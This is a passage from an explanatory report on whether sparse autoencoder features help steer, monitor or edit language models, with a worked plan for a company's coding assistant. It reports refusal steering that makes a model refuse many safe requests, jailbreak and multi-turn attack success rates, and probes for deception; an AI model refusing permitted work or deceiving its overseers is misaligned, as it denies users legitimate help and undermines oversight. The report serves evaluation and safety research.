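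Simpler activation statistics are no better at predicting an intervention's effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often latents fire with whether they have a causal role, in 20 SAEs. The overall rank correlation was only 0.24. It was 0.74 for SAEs that keep the k largest activations, but negative for the other three types, in which rarer latents were more likely to have a causal role. How closely a latent's direction matches a true feature is somewhat more informative. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that in its toy experiment, where some well-matched latents never fired, closer matches tended to have more specific ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.66. That figure pools one good SAE with one deliberately bad one, so part of it may reflect the difference between the two.

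### Interpretability scores and steering scores

The best-known evidence on whether interpretable features are good for steering compares whole SAEs instead of single latents. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed automated interpretability scores for 1,000 latents and sampled 100 of those for steering. They measured steering with the AxBench score, using ten ordinary instructions at six steering strengths.

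They then took every pair of SAEs and asked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the answers:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

The result for the version without ties was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The two scores therefore ranked about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This makes the interpretability score slightly helpful for choosing between two SAEs. The result doesn't show whether the score helps in choosing between two latents in the same SAE, because Wang and colleagues did not correlate the scores of individual latents.

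The correlation also depended on sparsity:

| Active latents per token (approximate) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's correlation is clearly different from zero. The six correlations average 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs differ from denser ones on both scores, rather than because interpretability itself helps with steering.

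### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

A low steering score for a whole SAE may just mean that most of its latents are bad for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* that some latents mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an understandable effect on the output. They proposed an output score to find the second kind. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the calculation has three steps:

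1. Apply the model's final output step directly to the latent's decoder direction, to find a set M of tokens that the direction promotes.
2. Run the model with and without amplifying the latent. In each run, calculate P(M) = (1 − r/|V|) · p, where r is the best rank and p the highest probability of any token in M, and |V| is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Subtract the value without amplification from the value with it.

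Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and amplifying a latent moves its best token from rank 500 to rank 1 and raises that token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.3. The factor based on rank rises only from 0.998 to almost 1, so nearly all of the output score of about 0.3 comes from the change in probability. The score uses the tokens that the decoder direction promotes and ignores the label, so a latent with the wrong label can still score highly. The score also seems better suited to concepts that have their own words, such as "bridge", than to concepts such as "errors in code", which a model can express with almost any tokens.

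Wang and colleagues' alternative doesn't specify any tokens. In the version they used, they measure the probability of the model's most likely next token and calculate

ΔC = −log p(top token, latent amplified) + log p(top token, unedited)

If the top token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, ΔC = 0.22 − 0.69 = −0.47. They call this the change in token confidence, and they look for latents with a large change in either direction. Steering scores, which can range from 0 to 2, rose with both methods:

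| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Each method roughly doubled the scores, which supports Arad and colleagues' main point, but the scores are still low. Token confidence's advantage over the output score is smaller than the average improvement of 52.52 per cent that Wang and colleagues report. That figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Comparing the scores directly gives improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent for the three models. The output score also did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may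 be due to chance.

When Wang and colleagues selected latents by token confidence, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22). They conclude that interpretability scores do not reliably predict which SAEs will steer best, and the result supports that. It does not show that the latents that steer best are hard to interpret, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE and not the selected latents.

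### Effects that change with the context

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time, a method they call feature-effect geometry analysis. If a latent always changes the output in the same direction, its effects lie along a single line. Such latents were rare in the three types of SAE they tested on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents.

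They explain the variation using the distinction between values and pointers in programming. A value-like latent carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like latent helps with an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it. The effects of value-like latents more often had a simple structure, though usually one with several directions, while the effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

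Suppose removing a copying latent lowers the score of the right word by 2 in each of 100 prompts, and the right word is different every time. Each word's average score across the prompts then falls by only 0.02. These averages make the latent's effect look negligible, though it matters in every prompt. Guo and colleagues instead measure the score of the correct answer, which would show a drop of 2 each time. The latent would still be useless for making the model write a particular word.

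The comparison between the two groups needs some caution, because Hoang and colleagues selected them differently. They found value-like latents by intervening to change facts about cities, but began their search for pointer-like latents with those that were active just before the answer. They also ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, with and without the latent, and did not restore the reconstruction error. This isolates the latent's contribution, but the company plans to restore the error, which could change the effects.

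The company should therefore look at the spread of effects as well as the average. An edit that prevents two bugs in Python for every one it adds in SQL might pass a test that pools all requests and still be unacceptable to customers who write SQL.

### Choosing by estimate and confirming by experiment

A sensible procedure uses gradients to narrow the search and real edits to decide. The company could follow these steps:

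1. Fix the edit and the outcome, as in the company's original plan.
2. Collect several hundred past requests, including ones where the assistant's code was correct, because an edit that repairs some functions may break others.
3. For each request, take the log-probability of a correct line minus that of a plausible buggy one. One backward pass then gives the estimated effect of zeroing every latent.
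4. Keep perhaps 20 latents for which zeroing should help on average and seldom hurts. If latent 41,207 has the wrong sign, this is a warning that it may help the model avoid bugs.
5. Zero each candidate for real on the same requests, let the model write whole functions, and run the tests. Drop any candidate that doesn't reduce failures.
6. Run the best candidate on 1,000 new requests, with and without the edit, and compare it with random edits of the same size.

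The test uses new requests because the best of 20 candidates will usually look better on the data used to select it than it really is. It also includes random edits, since pushing a model in an arbitrary direction can change its behaviour too, as it did in Lin and colleagues' jailbreak experiment.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 functions fail without the edit and 150 fail with it, because the edit repairs 80 and breaks 30. The failure rate falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 7. The company can be confident that the edit lowers the failure rate on requests like these, but not that it does so by the full 5 points planned.

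An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so the company can't rely on one if it keeps adding requests until the interval looks better. Checking an interval at five equally spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences for intervention experiments, which remain valid however often the researcher looks and whenever she stops. She can also concentrate on cases where she suspects the claim will fail, then reweight the results to match the population the claim is about. A version that adapts to how much the results vary was 10 to 30 times more efficient than a simpler one. Asiaee tested the method on models of handwritten digits and a known circuit in GPT-2, where some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The company could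 use this approach to add requests until it knows whether the drop is at least 5 points, provided that it chooses the method before looking at the results.

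## Testing whether control through a feature helps, and what else it changes

Suppose that in the trial, zeroing latent 41,207 cuts the share of failing functions from 20 to 15 per cent, and random edits of the same size don't help. The company might still do better by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions, which would take almost no effort. The edit might also have made the assistant worse at something the trial didn't measure, such as writing SQL or explaining code to a beginner.

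### Steering against prompting

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues compared SAE features with other ways of making a model write about a concept. They used AxBench, which scores answers for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. For fine-tuning with LoRA, they trained a small set of extra weights on answers that contained the concept. For ReFT-r1, their own method, they learned one direction per concept from labelled examples. For difference in means, the simplest method, they subtracted the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and steered along the result.

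These are the average scores, out of 2, over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe did worst of these six, although it was among the best at detecting the same concepts. Wu and colleagues also replaced each concept's original latent with the one that detected the concept best in labelled examples. This raised the AUC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The steering score did not improve and was 0.157.

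Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters if the question is how well SAEs capture concepts, but much less to a company choosing a tool, because the company benefits from prompting's advantage wherever it comes from. A better reason to look beyond prompting is that a user may be able to get the model to ignore its instructions, which AxBench doesn't test because it uses ordinary requests.

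### Choosing the features with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026. They suspected that the SAEs had done badly because of their labels, which a language model had written, so they used labels from people instead. On the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". The method has four steps:

1. Run posts from one of 11 forums through the model, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fires.
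2. For every pairing of a latent and a tag, predict that a post has the tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and score the predictions.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and latents with a low output score, which estimates how much a latent promotes particular words.
4. Keep the 50 best remaining pairs.

The score in step 2 is a calibrated version of F1:

F = 2TP / (2TP + r·FP + FN), with r = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

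TP is the number of tagged posts the latent flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it flags. The share of posts with the tag is π. The factor r adjusts the score to what it would be if that share were π₀, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so r is about 10. One latent catches 60 of them with 2 false alarms, and another catches 95 with 40 false alarms. Ordinary F1 is higher for the second latent (0.81 versus 0.74), but calibrated F1 is higher for the first (0.67 versus 0.32) because it counts each false alarm ten times. The method therefore selects for latents that rarely fire on the wrong topic, even if they miss many posts on the right one.

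Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma 2 9B with each pair on 20 instructions at 20 strengths. They used some of the instructions to choose the strength and the rest to score it. For several forums, the average score roughly matched AxBench's score for LoRA. Randomly chosen features with their public, automatically written labels did about as badly as they had in AxBench, and prompting still beat steering.

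Removing the output score made only a modest difference, even though it is the only step that measures a latent's effect on the output. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so the gain did not come only from better wording. Most of it seems to come from evidence about when the latents activate, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that latents with good explanations are also useful for control.

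Steering results did influence other choices, though. Jørgensen and Hansen chose π₀ and the 50-post minimum by testing how well features steered under different values, using seven forums and one layer. They kept another layer out of this tuning and report a general improvement across both. They also chose each pair's steering strength from its steering results. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, so this choice probably explains little of the gain.

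A larger difference is that AxBench fixed the concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could take the 50 best matches from all combinations of latent and tag and ignore any tag that no latent matched well. In AxBench, finding the latent that best detected the concept did not improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags were also easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. Their study therefore shows that some latents steer well and that labelled data can be used to find them. It gives less reason to expect a good latent for a specific concept that a company needs.

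The judge adds some noise to all these scores. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an ornithology feature and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge wrongly gave this 0 for the concept. Such errors make steering look worse than it is, but correcting them wouldn't make it more useful, since someone asking about Disney wouldn't want that answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs.

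### Detection against linear probes

For detection, the obvious baseline is a linear probe trained on the model's raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder latents with baselines of this kind on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token.

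Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, then used separate test data to measure whether including SAE probes among the options improved results. This avoided crediting an SAE probe that won by luck. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average test performance.

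They had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results under any of these conditions. The probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language.

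The labels helped somewhat on one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room". The SAE probe used eight latents, including one for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent, judged by its label, raised the AUC on the altered text by 0.024. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong enough baseline.

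Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), on a task closer to what a safety monitor does. They trained detectors for harmful requests, some hidden inside jailbreaks, and tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as one to put a quoted dangerous instruction into capital letters.

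A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Detectors that combined around 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem is that the SAE loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on new ones. Checking quality only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss. They also suspect that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE might not capture it in a short list of latents.

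Smith and colleagues mention two other comparisons, with different results. For biology-related misuse, researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs, which came from taking each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method can beat a probe that reads a single token, but does not consistently beat one that learns which tokens to attend to. For deceptive behaviour, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes did better.

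Researchers have had a few successes at removing a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In another, called SHIFT, researchers removed gender-related latents from a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, which made it less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* objects that this task is too simple, because latents for particular words, such as "she", may be enough to solve it. Word-level latents would not help much with a bias that isn't tied to particular words.

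### Using SAEs to find concepts instead

Peng and colleagues cite such results to support their view that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to acting on known ones. They attribute the failures at detection to the fact that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from. But discarding irrelevant detail can make a concept easier to learn from a few examples, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help. The experiments are much better evidence against SAE detectors than Peng and colleagues' argument is.

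Their case for discovery is stronger. One group trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline received, and turned the latents' labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

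A flawed latent is also more useful for discovery than for detection. Suppose a latent for headlines about protest misses half of them. A recall of 0.5 may make it useless as a detector, but it may still give a researcher the idea that protest matters. The researcher can then check every headline for protest without using the latent.

Researchers can also make discoveries with simpler tools. Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data when they noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts on which an ordinary linear probe scored highest. Testing whether features help with discovery therefore requires a baseline as much as testing whether they help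 with detection does.

The line between the two uses can also shift. Someone who discovers that a hiring tool responds to an applicant's hobbies will probably want to stop it, and would then be acting on a known concept. Peng and colleagues accept that better methods may make SAEs competitive at this. Jørgensen and Hansen's method let the SAE determine which of the tags to steer with, so the concept was partly an output of the method rather than fully known in advance. On that reading, their success fits Peng and colleagues' position fairly well, and may not show that SAEs have become competitive at acting on known concepts.

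### How the dose changes the result

Even a feature that controls the model better than the alternatives may make it worse in other ways, and how much worse depends on the steering strength. Doubling the strength might slightly increase the intended effect while making the model much worse at arithmetic. To detect this, the user needs to measure the intended effect, fluency and some unrelated abilities at several strengths.

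Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The study steered each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic called a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it.

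Steering within a moderate range often had the intended effect. Raising the steering strength of a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 cut the age-bias score on a standard test by 17 per cent and the disability-bias score by 7 per cent. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 per cent more often.

But steering the features also had other effects. Moving a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 per cent. None of these effects appeared in the MMLU scores. A steady score on a general exam is therefore weak evidence that an edit has no side effects, and the user also has to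 test related topics that the edit might affect.

These early results were fairly noisy because Anthropic estimated each probability from only 10 sampled answers per question. In preliminary tests, it also found that prompts hit and missed their target about as often as features did. The side effects therefore seem less likely to be a weakness specific to SAEs, but this also removes a reason to prefer SAEs to prompts.

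### Amplifying refusal

A clearer warning about dose came from a study of refusal the same year. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more dangerous requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail, collected the latents that fired during its refusal, and clamped each candidate to 12 on 250 test prompts. Most of the evidence for the latent they chose was therefore evidence about control from the start. They then compared clamping it to 10 and to 12 with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety:

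| Measure | No change | System prompt | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

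Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 5 percentage points but lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and by 34 points in mathematics. Someone who looked only at refusals would have chosen 12 despite these losses.

Amplifying the refusal feature predictably made the model refuse more safe requests, but it also unexpectedly lowered its scores on tests of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so the model was getting more questions wrong. On MMLU it had begun to favour option C. To test whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, they amplified a philosophy feature instead, and scores could fall even further. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strong steering in general rather than from a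 trade-off between safety and ability. A milder clamp on Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 per cent, but also cut mathematics scores from 79 to 61.

No method did best on every measure. The system prompt stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks than the higher clamp did, and barely lowered exam scores. But it refused fewer of the unsafe Wild Guard requests, and it refused 55 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, another test set, compared with 36 to 46 per cent for steering.

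O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as suspicious. If it flagged 5 per cent of ordinary requests, steering at the lower clamp would reduce the average score on questions like those in MMLU by about half a point (0.05 × 10.2). The user would also have to validate the classifier, since any attack it missed would reach the unsteered model.

### Removing knowledge

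The goal of unlearning is to make a model forget something, such as how to make a biological weapon, without affecting its other knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested SAEs for this in 2024, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Single features could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects outside biology. Removing several topics required using several features at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. Kantamneni and colleagues count the study among the few clear negative results for SAEs.

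Setting the features to zero did not work, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. Likewise, if zeroing latent 41,207 fails to reduce bugs, stronger suppression might still work. But the latent never takes negative values naturally, so pushing it below zero carries a greater risk of side effects.

### Predicting side effects before steering

The studies of bias, refusal and unlearning used models and SAEs that are now two years old, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones. Later work suggests that the basic difficulty remains. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, from January 2026, reproduced basic steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but found that the results were sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context.

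If side effects vary this much, it would help to know in advance which latents will cause the fewest. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 latents in each of four models. He measured two things for each latent. Write Δℓ for the change in the scores of all possible next tokens when the model is steered in one context. Then

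stability = average of |cos(Δℓ, average Δℓ)|

collateral = (average number of later latents that change by more than 0.05) / (average length of Δℓ)

Stability is 1 if steering always changes the output along the same line, and close to 0 if the change differs in every context. Collateral is the number of other latents the edit disturbs per unit of effect on the output.

Duan then predicted both from facts that don't require any steering, such as how close the latent's decoder direction lies to those of other latents. He picked a group of latents that should steer cleanly and a group that should not, and steered with both on new text:

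| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Collateral, clean group | Collateral, messy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The predictions helped with both measures on GPT-2, though the evidence for lower collateral was weaker. They helped only with stability on Pythia, and only with collateral on the two larger models. Collateral fell by about a quarter on Llama but only 4 per cent on Gemma. The most useful clue also differed between models, so a user would have to steer with a few hundred latents on each model to refit the predictor.

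Even the supposedly clean latents in Gemma and Llama had a stability of only about 0.2, meaning that their effects pointed in very different directions in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues found the same for most latents in Gemma 2 2B.

Duan's method could help the company shorten its list of candidates, as gradients do, but the company would still need to test the edit. He steered only at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and used one strength for the main comparison. When he doubled that strength on GPT-2, the advantage in collateral shrank. The number of other latents disturbed is also only a proxy for what users care about, since changing one latent might break the model's arithmetic even if changing 50 others does no harm.

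### A minimum test for the company

Zeroing a latent looks like an edit with only one dose, but the company can multiply the latent's natural activity by any number s:

x′ = x + (s − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

With s = 1 nothing changes, s = 0 is the planned ablation, and a negative s pushes the latent below zero. The company could then proceed as follows:

1. Give the rival methods the same data and the same amount of tuning. At a minimum these are a better instruction, a difference-in-means direction from the same examples of correct and buggy code, and random edits of the same size.
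2. Try each method at several strengths on one set of requests. For the instruction, try several wordings.
3. At every strength, measure the failing functions, the refusals and unfinished replies, and some tasks that the edit should not affect, such as SQL queries, explanations and general knowledge.
4. Choose the strength for each method by a rule written down beforehand, then run the chosen versions on new requests.

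The results of step 3 for latent 41,207 might look like this:

| Multiplier s | Functions that fail | Refused or unfinished | SQL queries that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 20% | 2.0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.0% | 12% |
| 0 | 15% | 2.3% | 13% |
| −1 | 13% | 4.1% | 17% |
| −3 | 26% | 15.0% | 35% |

A multiplier of −1 gives the fewest failures, but it raises refusals and unfinished replies by 2.1 percentage points, which exceeds the company's limit of 1 point. The best permitted choice here is therefore 0. The company's plan set no limit for SQL, so the company should add one before it looks at the new requests.

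The new sample has to be large enough to check the limits as well as the benefit. If the edit causes no new refusals in 1,000 requests, the true rate of new refusals is probably below 0.3 per cent. If it causes five new refusals, the rate could still be slightly above 1 per cent, and the company would need to test more requests before saying that the edit stays within the limit.

For the final comparison, the company can ask, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, whether adding the feature to the available tools improves the result. It should test the best instruction alone, the edit alone, and both together. If the instruction alone reduces failures to 14 per cent and adding the edit does not change that rate, the company has no reason to deploy the edit, even though it works on its own.

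## Moving features to another model

Suppose the edit to latent 41,207 passes its final comparison and the company starts using it. The company fine-tunes the assistant on customer feedback in March and switches to a larger model in June, but all its evidence about the edit comes from the December model. In educational testing terms, each new model is a new population, so the company needs some reason to think the latent works the same way in each one.

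### When a question works differently in another group

Testers call this property measurement invariance. A question is invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, group A) = P(correct | ability, group B)

A question that fails this condition shows differential item functioning. Kim and Chung looked for it in a language exam that 132,486 people took in a single administration. They split the test-takers into two groups by nationality or region, treating one as the original population and the other as the new one. The new group scored almost a full standard deviation higher on the first section, but its members may simply have known more, so Kim and Chung compared people with the same total score. About a fifth of the first section's 100 questions still functioned very differently in the two groups,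 compared with fewer than a tenth in the second section.

The second section nevertheless had the less comparable scores. Testing programmes convert raw scores to a common scale, usually with data from the original population. When Kim and Chung based the conversion on the new group's own answers instead, about 90 per cent of that group kept the same score on the first section, but 77 per cent gained a point on the second. Questions that favoured one group roughly offset those that favoured the other in the first section, while most of the second section's questions with large differences between the groups were harder for the new group.

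A whole dictionary may benefit from similar offsetting, since errors in some latents can matter little to the overall reconstruction. Someone who reuses a single latent is relying on one question from the test, so nothing offsets its errors. For the company's bug alarm with threshold t, invariance would mean

P(z > t | bug, old model) = P(z > t | bug, new model)

for each kind of bug. There are several ways for this to fail. The latent might average 3 on misspelled names after the update, down from 6. An alarm with a threshold of 4 would then miss most of them, but lowering the threshold to 2 might fix it. If the latent no longer fires on misspelled function names at all, no threshold will help. It is also possible that the latent fires exactly as before but later layers use it differently, so that zeroing it now breaks code that it used to repair.

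The company can run the same text through both models, an advantage over testers, who can't put the same person in both groups. However, Kim and Chung describe invariance as necessary but not sufficient for fair use, and a latent that works identically in both models will miss the same bugs in both.

When someone says that a feature transfers, they could mean that the SAE still reconstructs the activations, that the latent fires on the same text, that its label is still right, or that editing it has the same effect. Most of the published evidence is about reconstruction.

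### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually train a base model on raw text and then fine-tune it into a chat model. In 2024, researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and then tried each SAE on the other version. These are the results for web text on the chat models:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Increase in prediction loss |
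|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 101 | 69% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 126 | 61% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | 27 | 76% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | 18 | 59% | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | Chat | 60 | 79% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2B (first version) | Base | 219 | −1,499% | 6.99 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. On Mistral, the base SAE did nearly as well as the chat model's own. On Qwen, the base SAE explained less variance than the chat model's own but did less harm to the predictions. On Gemma, the base SAE's reconstructions were far worse than always guessing the average activation. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions.

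These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that begins a text and some line breaks. These tokens make up less than 1 per cent of the total, but including them cuts the variance that the base SAE explains from 61 to 32 per cent on Mistral, and from 59 to −160 per cent on Qwen. Training the Mistral SAE on a further 5 million tokens from the chat model raised the figure to 65 per cent, whereas training an SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. The researchers did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret.

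*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, measured on the model's own replies. SAEs trained on the base model increased the prediction loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, but explained less variance. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a small increase in loss is weak evidence that an SAE is suitable for studying refusals, because the SAE could miss the chat-specific features and still score well.

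Researchers have used SAEs trained on base models for more than reconstruction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) applied SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the chat version, which was better at answering questions about dangerous biology. Reconstruction increased the prediction loss by a similar amount in both models, 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. Both increases are large, since an increase of 0.863 typically reduces the probability of the right next token to about 42% of its original value. An SAE can therefore transfer well by this measure and still be mediocre in both models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), both the model and the type of text changed. OpenAI trained the SAE on GPT-4o's base model with pre-training documents, then applied it to chat conversations in post-trained versions.

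### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

High similarity between two models' raw activations might seem to guarantee that the latents carry over. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. He measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after, and then did the same for the latents of a fixed SAE with 262,000 latents:

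| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 50 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations hardly changed direction, while the latents changed a lot, especially in the late layer. One likely reason is that activations contain a large component that is the same on every token. For example, the vectors (10, 2) and (10, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but a latent that depends only on the second number would fall from 2 to zero.

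More than half of the drop for logical inference at layer 22 came within the first 400 training examples, so the company shouldn't exempt an update from testing just because it is small. But Chopra measured the change on held-out examples from the task the model had just learned, where it was probably largest. He also did not test whether the labels still fitted or whether edits still worked. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples is much lighter training than the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, so these figures may understate how far such reinforcement learning moves the latents.

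### Repeated updates

If a company updates its model several times, its SAE could gradually fit the model less well. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in which each generation of a model trains only on text written by the one before. They ran five generations of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 5 million tokens each, and a control series trained on the same amount of real text.

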